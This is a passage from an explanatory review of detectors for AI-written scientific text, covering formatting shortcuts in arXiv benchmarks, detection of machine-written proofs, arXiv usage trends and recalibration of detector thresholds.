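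The double-space cue was gone in COLING-2025, but line breaks still appeared in 90.6% of human abstracts and 26.3% of machine ones. In their summary, Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the line breaks to text extraction from PDF files, but M4's builders took the abstracts from a ready-made text corpus. The explanation given later in the same paper, that lines were already wrapped in the source, fits better.

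Voznyuk and Grabovoy also say that the probe matches or beats the winners of the two competitions, but this comparison is misleading. They trained and tested the probe on abstracts from a single collection. SemEval's entrants trained on arXiv and other sources but had to classify student essays, including some by GPT-4, which had written none of their training texts. COLING's entrants were also tested on sources missing from their training data. In addition, the 97.5% accuracy that Voznyuk and Grabovoy quote for SemEval comes from an unofficial entry; the official winner reached 96.9%. The probe shows that the arXiv data contain an easy shortcut, but it would probably have done badly in either contest.

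### Changing the layout and nothing else

A dataset can contain a shortcut that a particular detector doesn't use. To test whether a detector uses it, Voznyuk and Grabovoy change a text's layout but not its words, and check whether the detector's score changes. They call the altered text a format counterfactual. A program removes everything except letters and digits from both versions and checks that the results are identical.

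Take an invented machine-written abstract, which arrives as one unbroken line: "We study how crystal defects scatter phonons in thin silicon films. Our model predicts a drop in thermal conductivity as the film becomes thinner. Measurements on four samples agree with the prediction." In the layout of a human arXiv abstract, it would look like this:

```
We study how crystal defects scatter phonons in thin silicon films.  Our
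model predicts a drop in thermal conductivity as the film becomes thinner.
Measurements on four samples agree with the prediction.
```

The abstract has the same 32 words in the same order but has gained two line breaks and a double space after the first sentence. Voznyuk and Grabovoy measure the line lengths, double spaces, curly quotes and dashes in each set's human texts and reproduce them at the same rates.

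Any edit can change some detectors' results, so the experiment has to separate the effect of the human layout from the effect of editing itself. As a placebo, Voznyuk and Grabovoy also reformat the same abstract in the layout typical of the set's machine texts. They count only the human layout's effect beyond that of the placebo as reliance on formatting.

Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score for text $x$, $\tau$ its threshold, $x_H$ the text in human layout and $x_M$ the text in machine layout. Let $T$ be the set of machine texts that the detector flagged in their original form. The Artifact Reliance Score, net of placebo, is the share of these correct decisions that the human layout reverses, minus the share that the machine layout reverses:

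$$\text{ARS}_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(x_H) < \tau] - \mathbf{1}[s(x_M) < \tau]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The other statistic measures how far the score falls, on average, over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all machine texts, including those that the detector missed. It is the drop under the human layout minus the drop under the placebo. The original score cancels out, which leaves

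$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{M}}\big[s(x_M) - s(x_H)\big]$$

The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives four machine-written abstracts these invented scores:

| Abstract | Original | Human layout | Machine layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

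The detector originally flags A and B. The human layout reverses its decision on B, and the placebo reverses neither decision, so the Artifact Reliance Score is 1 out of 2, or 50%. The average shift, which is the average difference between the last two columns, is only 0.175. Voznyuk and Grabovoy use it as their main statistic because it does not depend on a threshold or on which texts the detector originally flagged.

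### How three public detectors responded

They applied the test to three freely available detectors that were not trained on these benchmarks: a RoBERTa model trained on HC3's questions and answers, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, and RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that paraphrases text to escape detection. The ranges below cover the three arXiv sets, each with 500 machine-written abstracts.

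| Detector | Machine abstracts flagged at first | Correct decisions reversed, net of placebo | Average score shift, net of placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

Re-wrapping the lines reversed 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions. The paper's summary gives this share as 20% to 27%, but those figures are the average shift in the detector's score. The detector also caught few abstracts before re-wrapping. On M4 it flagged 183 of 500, and re-wrapping reduced that number by a net 58%, about 106 abstracts or 21% of the total.

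The average shift in score is a safer guide than the share of decisions reversed. Re-wrapping reversed up to 18% of RADAR's correct decisions but hardly changed its scores on average. RADAR flagged few of the abstracts to begin with, and a small change in score can push a borderline text below the threshold.

Selection could still explain the HC3 detector's result, because the texts that a weak detector catches may be those with the most machine-like layout, which have the furthest to move. IDMGSP provides a good control because its cue runs the other way, with line breaks in 24% of the machine-written introductions and none of the human ones. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, imposing the machine layout should reverse more correct decisions than imposing the human layout. The machine layout reversed 41.8% of correct decisions and the human layout 7.9%. The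 average shift was −0.171 (95% interval −0.206 to −0.138), whereas selection alone could only have pushed it up. On CHEAT, where the layouts do not differ, the shift was −0.010, indistinguishable from zero.

For all three detectors, giving human texts the machine layout changed at most 2% of the correct decisions, so an author with an unwrapped abstract runs little extra risk of a false accusation from them. Adding line breaks to machine text, however, can make the HC3 detector much less likely to catch it. All three detectors are old and missed more than half of the machine abstracts in nearly every arXiv test. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did not test current commercial detectors this way.

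### Why some models cannot see the line breaks

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding and keeps line breaks and extra spaces. DeBERTa-v3's uses SentencePiece, which discards line breaks and reduces runs of spaces to one. The two versions of the abstract about silicon films therefore become different tokens in RoBERTa but identical tokens in DeBERTa, however much either model is trained.

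When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both on the unaltered arXiv sets and tested them on held-out texts from the same set, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Trained and tested on | Surface probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

Anyone choosing a detector from these results would pick RoBERTa, and the choice would rest on a tokenizer's treatment of white space. (The table also contradicts a claim in the paper's summary that the probe outperformed every detector on the arXiv sets. It beat DeBERTa, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, but RoBERTa equalled or beat the probe.)

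DeBERTa's 0.711 on SemEval's abstracts doesn't show that the arXiv task is hard without line breaks. Simple word frequencies, which can't reveal line breaks either, achieve 0.880 on the same set. Voznyuk and Grabovoy concede that a larger or better-tuned model might have scored higher, and *M4* provides direct evidence of this. Wang and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual encoder that also uses SentencePiece, on arXiv abstracts by people and by ChatGPT. Its accuracy was 99.0%, and 94.5% when given only the first 125 characters of each abstract. The two results don't conflict, because ChatGPT was the only generator in that test, whereas Voznyuk and Grabovoy's M4 set mixes five.

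Tokenizers may also explain a puzzling result in *M4*. RoBERTa was nearly perfect in-domain, but its accuracy often fell sharply in other domains. ELECTRA was slightly worse in-domain and much better elsewhere. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on Reddit answers by an OpenAI model, ELECTRA was right 87.9% of the time, while RoBERTa was close to chance. Wang and colleagues credit ELECTRA's pre-training, in which it learned to spot replaced words. But ELECTRA's tokenizer also drops line breaks, so it could not have learned a layout cue, and no experiment in *M4* tests the two explanations separately.

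### From 0.333 to 0.652

Detectors that rely on the shortcut do badly outside the M4 family. Voznyuk and Grabovoy took the RoBERTa detectors trained on raw arXiv abstracts and tested them on the four sets with a separate origin: two from GPABench2, plus CHEAT and IDMGSP. They call these sets format-clean, though IDMGSP has the reversed cue. Detectors that had scored 0.995 or more on test data from the same source as their training data scored 0.333 on each of the four.

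A detector that gives every text the same label gets this score in a balanced test, because its F1 is 0.667 for that class and 0 for the other. The detectors had learned to look for line breaks, and when the line breaks no longer differed, they stopped distinguishing between texts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy do not report which label the texts received. If the detectors had learned to treat wrapped lines as a sign of human writing, they would flag every unwrapped abstract as machine-written, and an editor who relied on them would wrongly accuse people who had written their own abstracts.

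They then normalised the format before training, and the average score on the same four sets rose to 0.652. Scores averaged about 0.74 for the detector trained on COLING-2025, 0.68 for SemEval-2024 and 0.53 for M4. Random guessing would score 0.5. Normalising removes a false cue, but the detector must still learn a true one that carries over to other datasets, and the M4 detector mostly did not.

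Over all ten sets and all the transfers between them, the effect was modest:

| RoBERTa trained on | In-domain macro-F1 | Out-of-domain macro-F1 | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| Normalised text | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |

Voznyuk and Grabovoy correctly report that normalising closes a third of the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores, but 0.074 of the reduction comes from a lower in-domain score and only 0.030 from better performance in other domains. The gap shrinks mainly because normalising gives a more accurate estimate of the detector, and less because it improves the detector. Normalising changed little for DeBERTa, which had no access to most of the removed formatting.

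A more elaborate remedy failed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave each training text less weight the more confidently the surface probe classified it, hoping the detector would concentrate on texts without an obvious cue. On the arXiv sets, the probe was about 99% confident about nearly every text, so almost every text received almost no weight, and on SemEval's abstracts the trained detector again gave every text the same label. Over all ten sets, adding the weights to normalisation brought the out-of-domain score back down to 0.657.

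### A warning that does not predict transfer

The probe takes seconds to run, and across the ten sets its macro-F1 predicts how strongly the HC3 detector depends on formatting, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The word-frequency classifier's score does not predict this, so the relationship is specific to surface features and not just due to some sets being easier.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy expected the same diagnostics to predict the generalisation gap, but found that they did not. The rank correlation with the gap was −0.16 for the probe's score, −0.24 for the formatting features alone and −0.33 for the Artifact Reliance Score. None was distinguishable from zero, and all were negative when positive correlations were expected. With only ten sets, six of them from one family, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed.

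Another reason is probably that each detector's gap is averaged over the nine other sets, and for an arXiv-trained detector, two of those are arXiv sets with much the same line breaks. A detector that has learned only layout will transfer very well to them. This is a problem across the M4 family. Someone who trains a detector on M4 and treats good results on SemEval-2024 or COLING-2025 abstracts as independent confirmation may have confirmed only that the abstracts have similar line breaks.

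### Real differences of style

The machine abstracts can still be told apart from human ones without formatting cues. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, formatting features are close to useless, but word frequencies alone give a macro-F1 of at least 0.99. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trace much of the separation to average word length, which reformatting can't change. Liu, Yao and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT used longer words, more determiners and gerunds, and fewer personal pronouns than human authors.

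These habits are a more reliable cue than line breaks. Within each of GPABench2's three writing tasks, CheckGPT kept an F1 of at least 0.978 when trained on one discipline and tested on another. It also scored 0.995 on M4's ChatGPT arXiv abstracts without further training. GPABench2 has no line-break cue for CheckGPT to learn, so ChatGPT's wording was apparently enough for detection. When Liu, Yao and colleagues deleted or replaced 76 of ChatGPT's characteristic words and phrases, CheckGPT still detected 82% to 93% of the abstracts ChatGPT had written from titles, depending on the discipline.

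But a real difference in style can be nearly as specific to one dataset as a formatting artefact. Every machine text in GPABench2's main collection and in CHEAT comes from one model, GPT-3.5, so the near-perfect scores measure how well detectors recognise abstracts that model wrote in 2023. DAGPap22 falls between a formatting artefact and a general difference in style. Chamezopoulos and colleagues suspect that entrants did so well because the summarising program behind some of the fake papers often opened with phrases such as "This paper is focused on". Normalising the format would not remove these phrases, but they are a habit of one program and reveal little about machine writing in general. The organisers switched to other generation methods for the 2024 contest, and the best entrants again scored above 99%.

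Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend that anyone releasing a benchmark first give the human and machine texts the same format, then publish the surface probe's score with the data. Both steps take little effort and would have caught the double spaces in M4, but not the stock openings in DAGPap22. Catching those requires test texts from a generator that was not used to produce the training set.

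## Why is mathematical writing harder to judge?

Mathematics is the field where researchers have best measured how detectors perform on text unlike the kind they were built for. Much of a proof is formulas, and the words between them follow conventions that leave an author fewer choices than ordinary prose does. A PDF stores a formula as symbols placed on a page, so software that extracts the text can scramble the formula. Developers have also concentrated on prose. Pangram's technical report on version 4 of its detector gives a detection rate above 99%, but the evaluation excludes mathematical prompts.

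The problem also exists outside mathematics journals. ICLR accepted 39.6% of the 2026 submissions that contained a proof and 34.2% of the rest. Papers with proofs may have been better, but the difference gives authors a reason to add a proof, which a language model can now write.

### One passage in three forms

In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra took human-written passages from arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021 and never revised afterwards. Some passages are proofs, and the others are paragraphs of prose that may include short formulas. The researchers removed one passage from a paper, gave a language model the rest of the paper's LaTeX source, and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style and at about the same length. They used ten open models and five "frontier" models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). This produced about 47,000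 pairs of proofs and 45,000 pairs of prose passages.

The two passages in each pair have the same topic, the same position in the paper and roughly the same length. Huang and colleagues discarded the 0.3% of machine-written passages that repeated much of the original's wording.

They prepared each passage as LaTeX source, as text extracted from a PDF, and as an image of the typeset page. Take an average of squares, which an author types like this:

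```
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2
```

After extraction from the PDF, it might come out like this:

```
1 n n X i=1 x2 i
```

In the extracted text, the fraction bar is missing, the summation sign has become a letter, and nothing marks the 2 as an exponent. The image keeps all three and loses only what typesetting hides, such as whether the author typed dollar signs or brackets around a formula. The text was extracted with PyMuPDF, which Pangram also used to read uploaded PDFs in version 3.1 of its detector, so the test on extracted text probably resembles what happens when an editor uploads a submission.

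Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the language model Qwen3.5-27B for each form. They named the paper after SnapJudge, the copy that reads images. They set the thresholds on separate pools of about 350,000 human passages.

### A misplaced threshold and damaged formulas

These are the detection rates on passages written by the five frontier models. The false positive rate is 0.1%, except in the rows for Pangram's own labels, which use the company's stricter threshold.

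| Detector | Input | Proofs | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, own labels | Extracted text | 32.4% | 69.4% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | LaTeX | 36.3% | 79.7% |
| Pangram 4, recalibrated | Extracted text | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Pangram 4, recalibrated | LaTeX | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Trained on this material | Extracted text | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| Trained on this material | LaTeX | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Trained on this material (SnapJudge) | Page image | 91.8% | 92.8% |

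On LaTeX source, recalibrating Pangram's threshold alone raises its detection rate for proofs from 36.3% to 87.5%. Its scores already separated most machine proofs from human ones, but the threshold was too high for mathematics. Some of the gain comes from accepting more false positives, since Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.004% for its own labels. That doesn't explain SnapJudge's lead, because SnapJudge still caught 78.2% of the proofs at a comparable false positive rate of 0.005%.

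Even after recalibration, Pangram reaches only 65.6% on extracted text, 22 points below its result on LaTeX. Extraction damages the text, but most of the evidence survives in a form that Pangram handles badly, since the detector trained on extracted text caught 87.7% of the proofs from the same kind of input. The detectors trained for the purpose scored about 6 points lower on extracted text than on LaTeX, which is a better estimate of the loss from the damage itself. Using the image recovered 4 of those points.

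With Pangram's own labels, using LaTeX rather than extracted text appears to make little difference for proofs (36.3% against 32.4%). The file format's effect is visible only when the threshold is set correctly.

The recalibrated figures for Pangram are less certain than they look. To limit costs, Huang and colleagues set its threshold on only 3,000 human passages, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to just three passages, and the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.3%. They also tested Pangram on the same passages they used to set the threshold, which favours it slightly. Recalibration does not always fix a commercial detector. On LaTeX proofs, it raised the earlier version 3.3.2 from 13.4% to only 36.8%.

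Pangram caught fewer of the proofs, 50.0%, when it was recalibrated on text produced by optical character recognition, which turns an image of a page back into text. Huang and colleagues explain that such software can insert symbols that language models often use, which raises the scores of human passages and requires a higher threshold. A detector that they trained on the recognised text reached 86.1%, so here too Pangram's low rate was mostly due to unfamiliarity with this kind of text.

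The other public detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, caught at most 1.3% of the frontier models' proofs in either form. A simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs caught 30.8% of the LaTeX proofs.

In *Pangram 3.3*, the documentation for an earlier version of the detector, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) list dense equations among the material most prone to false positives, and advise users to upload plain text or Word files instead of PDFs. In Huang and colleagues' sample, however, version 4 mostly made the opposite error, missing about two-thirds of the machine proofs and labelling only one human passage as AI-assisted. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) provides weak evidence of a similar pattern. In its texts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's scores fell slightly as the share of non-alphabetic tokens rose, but the correlation of −0.15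 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The advice about PDFs holds up better. The documentation for version 4.1 still warns of artefacts from PDF extraction, as Las Vergnas notes.

Editors often encounter a machine-written proof in a paper otherwise written by a person. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues put the machine passages back into the original papers, typeset the papers again and cropped sections of the pages. SnapJudge flagged 88.4% of the crops that contained only machine text, and 66.1% of those in which machine text took up less than a quarter of the crop's height.

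### Formulas, wording and correctness

Detection rates fall as formulas take up more of a passage. But the three detectors trained on this material stay above 75% even on the passages with the most mathematics, so formulas do not simply dilute the evidence.

To test whether formulas help detection, Huang and colleagues deleted them from the LaTeX source or replaced them with placeholders, then ran the same detector again. The detection rate dropped sharply. They conclude that equations carry evidence of authorship beyond the words. That is plausible, since an author chooses how to name variables, where to break a derivation and which steps to display. But the detector had never been trained on text with its formulas removed or replaced, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The researchers avoided this problem with their simple classifiers by retraining them without the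 symbols, and those lost only about two points on proofs. When trained on the symbols alone, the same classifiers failed almost completely. If formulas do contain useful evidence, finding it takes a much larger model.

Errors do not seem to explain why machine proofs stand out. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, to rate 1,100 pairs of proofs for correctness and similarity of argument. Their detectors caught most of the machine proofs rated correct, at rates a few percentage points below those for the machine proofs rated incorrect. They flagged none of the human proofs rated incorrect.

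The judge was imperfect. In a separate check with a different prompt, it rated the flaws in 17 proofs that reviewers had found faulty and 13 that reviewers had called correct. When each faulty proof was paired with each correct one, the judge gave the faulty proof the worse rating in 81% of pairs. The group of "correct" machine proofs therefore probably includes some wrong ones, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Still, the judge would have to be much worse to hide a strong dependence on errors.

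A detector that relied on errors would also be unlikely to work for long, because models are getting better at mathematics. In July 2026, for instance, Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem.

### New generators and unfamiliar text

Huang and colleagues trained smaller versions of their detectors, leaving out four of the frontier models in turn. SnapJudge lost an average of 6.8 points on proofs, but the loss varied widely, with none on GPT-5.1 and almost 12 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The LaTeX detector lost more, 11.0 points on average. Huang and colleagues suspect that it relied partly on markup habits that differ between models, such as whether they put dollar signs or brackets around a formula. Typesetting removes these markup differences, much as normalising the format removed the line breaks in the arXiv benchmarks.

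That test turned out to be too kind. While they were preparing the paper, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out, and they had each model write 100 proofs and 100 prose passages in the same way. These are the detection rates for proofs at a false positive rate of 0.005%:

| Detector | Five earlier frontier models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX | 82.4% | 39.5% | 42.9% |
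| Extracted text | 75.2% | 27.4% | 39.1% |
| SnapJudge | 78.2% | 19.9% | 42.7% |
| SnapJudge, retrained | – | 75.3% | 59.4% |

Pangram 4, with its own labels, caught 10.8% and 14.6% of these proofs from extracted text.

The threshold here is stricter than in the held-out test, which makes losses look larger, and with about 100 proofs, each figure could be off by nearly 10 points. Even so, SnapJudge's 58-point drop on GPT-6 Astra is much larger than the earlier drop of 6.8 points. The models in the held-out test came out around the same time as those in the training set, and a new release may write less like any of them. The result also undermines the idea that image-based detectors transfer best to new generators, because SnapJudge lost more than the LaTeX detector did on GPT-6 Astra's proofs and on both models' prose.

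Huang and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by retraining the detectors with 1,150 added passages by the two new models, about 1.5% of the training data. The last row shows the results. The LaTeX detector improved little on prose, however, rising from 46.5% to 53.0% for GPT-6 Astra and from 41.5% to 42.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. None of the detectors flagged a human passage from these test sets before or after retraining. Such a detector will therefore probably miss most of the output of each new generator until its developers retrain it.

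A change of subject did far less harm. Huang and colleagues tried the detectors on four public collections with little mathematics in them:

| Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | MIRAGE | Peer reviews | RAID | EditLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapJudge | 99.5% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 100.0% |
| Their extracted-text detector | 99.7% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Binoculars | 24.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% | 19.4% |

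With thresholds set on mathematical papers, the detectors kept their false positive rate at or below 0.02% here, whereas Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa detector flagged 60.4% of human texts from unfamiliar sources. So a fine-tuned detector can keep its false positive rate low outside its domain. The reason for the difference is unclear from this comparison, because SnapJudge uses a far larger model, more varied generators in its training set and a much stricter threshold.

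Moving from mathematics to these collections probably helped as well, because their machine texts seem easier to detect. Binoculars caught 77.1% of the machine texts in RAID but almost none of the frontier models' proofs. SnapJudge's scores don't work as probabilities in the new domains, however. In a sample weighted to contain equal amounts of human and machine text, only 62.8% of the outside texts it scored between 0.8 and 0.95 were machine-written.

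All the false positive rates for mathematics were measured on human passages from before 2022. The Qwen model behind the detectors was probably trained on many of the papers they came from, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may respond partly to whether a text was in its underlying model's training data. If so, a proof that a person writes today, which cannot have been in that data, would be more likely to be falsely flagged than the tests suggest. Huang and colleagues point out that nearly all trained detectors share this weakness, because nobody can guarantee that a text from the internet after 2022 is wholly human.

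### Machine-written mathematics on arXiv

Huang and colleagues also applied their LaTeX detector to arXiv papers from 2018 to 2026. They sampled papers containing proofs from each month and tested one proof and one prose passage per paper, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. In the pre-ChatGPT years they examined, the detector flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of prose passages.

| Share flagged | Mathematics, prose | Mathematics, proofs | Computer science, prose | Computer science, proofs | Other fields, prose | Other fields, proofs |
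|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | 6.0% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 23.1% | 17.6% | 40.8% | 39.8% | 40.7% | 37.5% |

Mathematicians started using AI to write later, and in every field its use in proofs lagged behind its use in prose. In computer science, that lag has almost disappeared. The "other fields" sample is unusual because most physics and biology papers contain no formal proof. Elazar and Antoniak counted physics papers of all kinds, and by their 2025 figures, Pangram flagged the abstracts of about 10% of them, compared with 23% in computer science.

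The flagged share of computer-science prose fell from a peak of 47.6% in May 2026 to 40.8% by August, too large a drop to be explained by sampling. *MELD* (2026), which tracks arXiv with a different detector, reports a similar fall in the artificial-intelligence category, from 47% in January to 30% in June. Authors may be using generators less, but they may equally have switched to newer ones that the detectors miss. Given what happened with GPT-6 Astra, a fall in the flagged share is poor evidence that use has fallen.

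Submission counts provide a check that doesn't need a detector. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI agent carry out the analysis under his direction, found that mathematics papers without a computer-science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. There were 79% more of these papers in August 2026 than in August 2025. Over that year, the flagged share of mathematical prose rose from 8.2% to 23.1%. If those shares apply to all of these papers, the number with a flagged passage grew by about 33 for every 79 papers added, so machine-written prose would account for at most a little over 40% of the growth. This estimate is crude because the two samples differ and the detector misses some machine text.

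The remainder might come from authors who use AI for the mathematics but write the paper themselves. Contaldi found that growth was strongest in fields that depend on formal reasoning. In high-energy physics, growth in theoretical papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. A detector that responds to wording cannot measure AI use that is confined to the mathematics.

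### Polished passages

Some of the flagged passages may be human work that a model reworded. The detectors described so far classify text only as human-written or AI-generated, and they flag many human texts that AI has polished. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a version with three classes: human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated. For the polished class, they had a model rewrite human passages once, instructing it to improve fluency and clarity while keeping the meaning.

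In tests on passages made in the same way, the three-class SnapJudge classified every human passage as human-written. It classified 79.5% of machine proofs and only 0.1% of polished proofs as AI-generated. It was much worse at recognising polishing, and labelled 68.8% of polished proofs human-written.

On recent arXiv papers, the three-class versions of the detector that read LaTeX or extracted text labeled at most 1.1% of windows AI-polished in any month, while the share labeled AI-generated reached 31.1%. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that authors now commonly go beyond polishing. They may be right, but their polished class represents a single rewrite on a single instruction, which is a narrow model of what authors do. According to their own statement on AI use, they drafted most of the main text, had Claude models polish it and then revised it again, and they wrote some passages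 in Chinese for the models to translate. Their training data contain no class for text of that kind. In the public demonstration of the detector, they now merge the polished class with the human one and report only text that it classifies as AI-generated.

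## What helps a detector carry over to a new field?

The easiest remedy is recalibration, which needs only human-written text from the new field. Other remedies change the detector itself and require labelled examples, a large collection of scientific text, a different training method or a pool of new submissions.

### Resetting the threshold

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives an exact rule for recalibrating the threshold. The detector scores $m$ human-written texts from the new domain, and the threshold is the $(m-k)$-th lowest score, where $k = \lfloor \alpha m \rfloor$ and $\alpha$ is the target false positive rate. With 1,000 texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score, and at most 10 of the texts score above it.

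On new texts the rate will differ, even if the calibration texts are a random sample of the field. The statistics of ranked samples give the likely range for a target of 1%:

| Human texts used | Texts above the threshold | Likely true rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.31% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 0.68% to 1.5% |

*IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas, sets a threshold only where at least 25 false positives are expected in the calibration set. By that standard, a 1% target requires 2,500 human texts and a 0.1% target requires 25,000. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) easily meets the standard, using 30,925 abstracts to set a 1% threshold. A small field's journals may not have that many.

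Without this step, a detector can flag many more human texts than intended. Tang and colleagues set thresholds for eight detectors to flag at most 5% of human texts on one benchmark, but on another benchmark the same thresholds flagged between 3.87% and 30.20%. The calibration texts must also match the new ones in length. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Binoculars flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens when its threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5%.

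The best texts for calibrating a detector are older ones from the same source as the suspect texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested its detector on earlier web pages from the population it was studying. The detector's thresholds had been set on benchmark text to give a 1% false positive rate, but the rates on these pages were higher. The errors clustered on particular websites, which would be expected if the detector was reacting to page templates. A journal's house format might have a similar effect.

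Recalibrating a detector to flag less human text can make it miss much more machine text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a fine-tuned detector for Kazakh flagged 9.5% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5. Recalibration reduced this to 1.3%, but detection of text by KazLLM, a generator missing from the training data, fell from 77.8% to 33.3%. Detection of Gemma-4's text stayed at 100%. Adding KazLLM and another missing generator to the training data brought detection of KazLLM's text back up to 63.0%.

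Recalibration worked well for Pangram on LaTeX proofs because its scores already separated most human proofs from machine-written ones. But in *CrisisFake*, the scores of human and machine-written posts overlapped heavily. At its original threshold, the detector OSM-Det caught 39.0% of machine-written posts and flagged 37.8% of human ones. After recalibration, it caught only 10.4% of machine-written posts and still flagged 6.7% of human ones.

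### A few labelled abstracts

When a detector's scores for human and machine-written texts overlap, it needs to learn from labelled texts in the new field. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how many it needed in 2022. They used GPT-2 to generate the machine-written texts, so their accuracy figures are out of date.

They simulated both a forger and a defender. The forger trained GPT-2 further on abstracts from the Semantic Scholar collection, most of them biomedical, and used it to write new ones. The defender had no access to this generator and had to build a stand-in from another collection, CORE. They mixed the stand-in's abstracts with an equal number of human-written ones to form the "proxy" data, which came from biomedicine, physics or both.

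Rodriguez and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the proxy data, then again on a few abstracts from the forger's collection, correctly labeled as though by an expert. They tested it on 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written abstracts.

Biomedical proxy data alone gave an accuracy of at most 0.67, when guessing would give 0.5. With 100 expert-labelled abstracts and no proxy data, accuracy was 0.68. The two together reached 0.89, but only with the right amount of proxy data. These are the results with 100 labelled abstracts:

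| Proxy abstracts | Biomedicine | Both fields | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

With 10,000 physics abstracts as proxy data, the detector did worse than with no proxy data, possibly because of the training schedule. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated small datasets more often, so 100, 500 and 1,000 proxy abstracts all amounted to 8,000 training examples, the same number as in the second round, which used the 100 labelled abstracts. With 10,000 proxy abstracts, the first round grew to 80,000 examples. The detector had probably learned the peculiarities of physics abstracts and of the stand-in generator too thoroughly for the short second round to undo.

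Another of their experiments, which trained detectors on paragraphs from biomedical papers, supports this explanation. The proxy and test data came from separate parts of the same collection. With 100 labelled paragraphs, increasing the number of proxy paragraphs from 1,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94. More proxy data did harm only when it differed from the target data. Even the biomedical abstracts differed somewhat from the target, because the stand-in generator used different source texts and a different sampling setting from the forger's.

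More recent results also depend on how much labelled text is available. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify the academic texts in FAID as human, machine or mixed. Further training on a separate set of labelled texts from an unfamiliar domain raised its accuracy on that domain from 72.7% to 91.5%. When the generators were unfamiliar too, the same step raised accuracy from 67.7% to 88.2%. The gains were much smaller when they adapted to general text with ten texts per class, and in the attribution tests on MGT-Academic.

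### Further pretraining on scientific text

A language model can learn a field's vocabulary from unlabeled text. Before training RoBERTa-large as a detector, Rodriguez and colleagues continued its original training, in which it predicts hidden words, on 916,074 abstracts from science, engineering and mathematics.

This version reached 0.91 with biomedical proxy data and 100 labels. It needed 500 labels to do as well with proxy data from physics or from a mixture of the two fields. Pretraining helped most where the ordinary model had struggled, which was when there was a lot of proxy data from the wrong field and few labels from the right one. A model already trained on technical terms from many fields may be less likely to treat an unfamiliar term as a sign of authorship.

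The pretraining collection included biomedical abstracts, so the model had already been trained on text from the target field. The experiment doesn't show how much pretraining on physics and biomedicine would help with a field such as history.

### Who could supply the labels?

Rodriguez and colleagues assumed that an expert could label the abstracts correctly. That was reasonable with GPT-2. For example, one of its sample abstracts on mineralogy digresses into "magnetic isotope data for Magnesite" in Pennsylvania.

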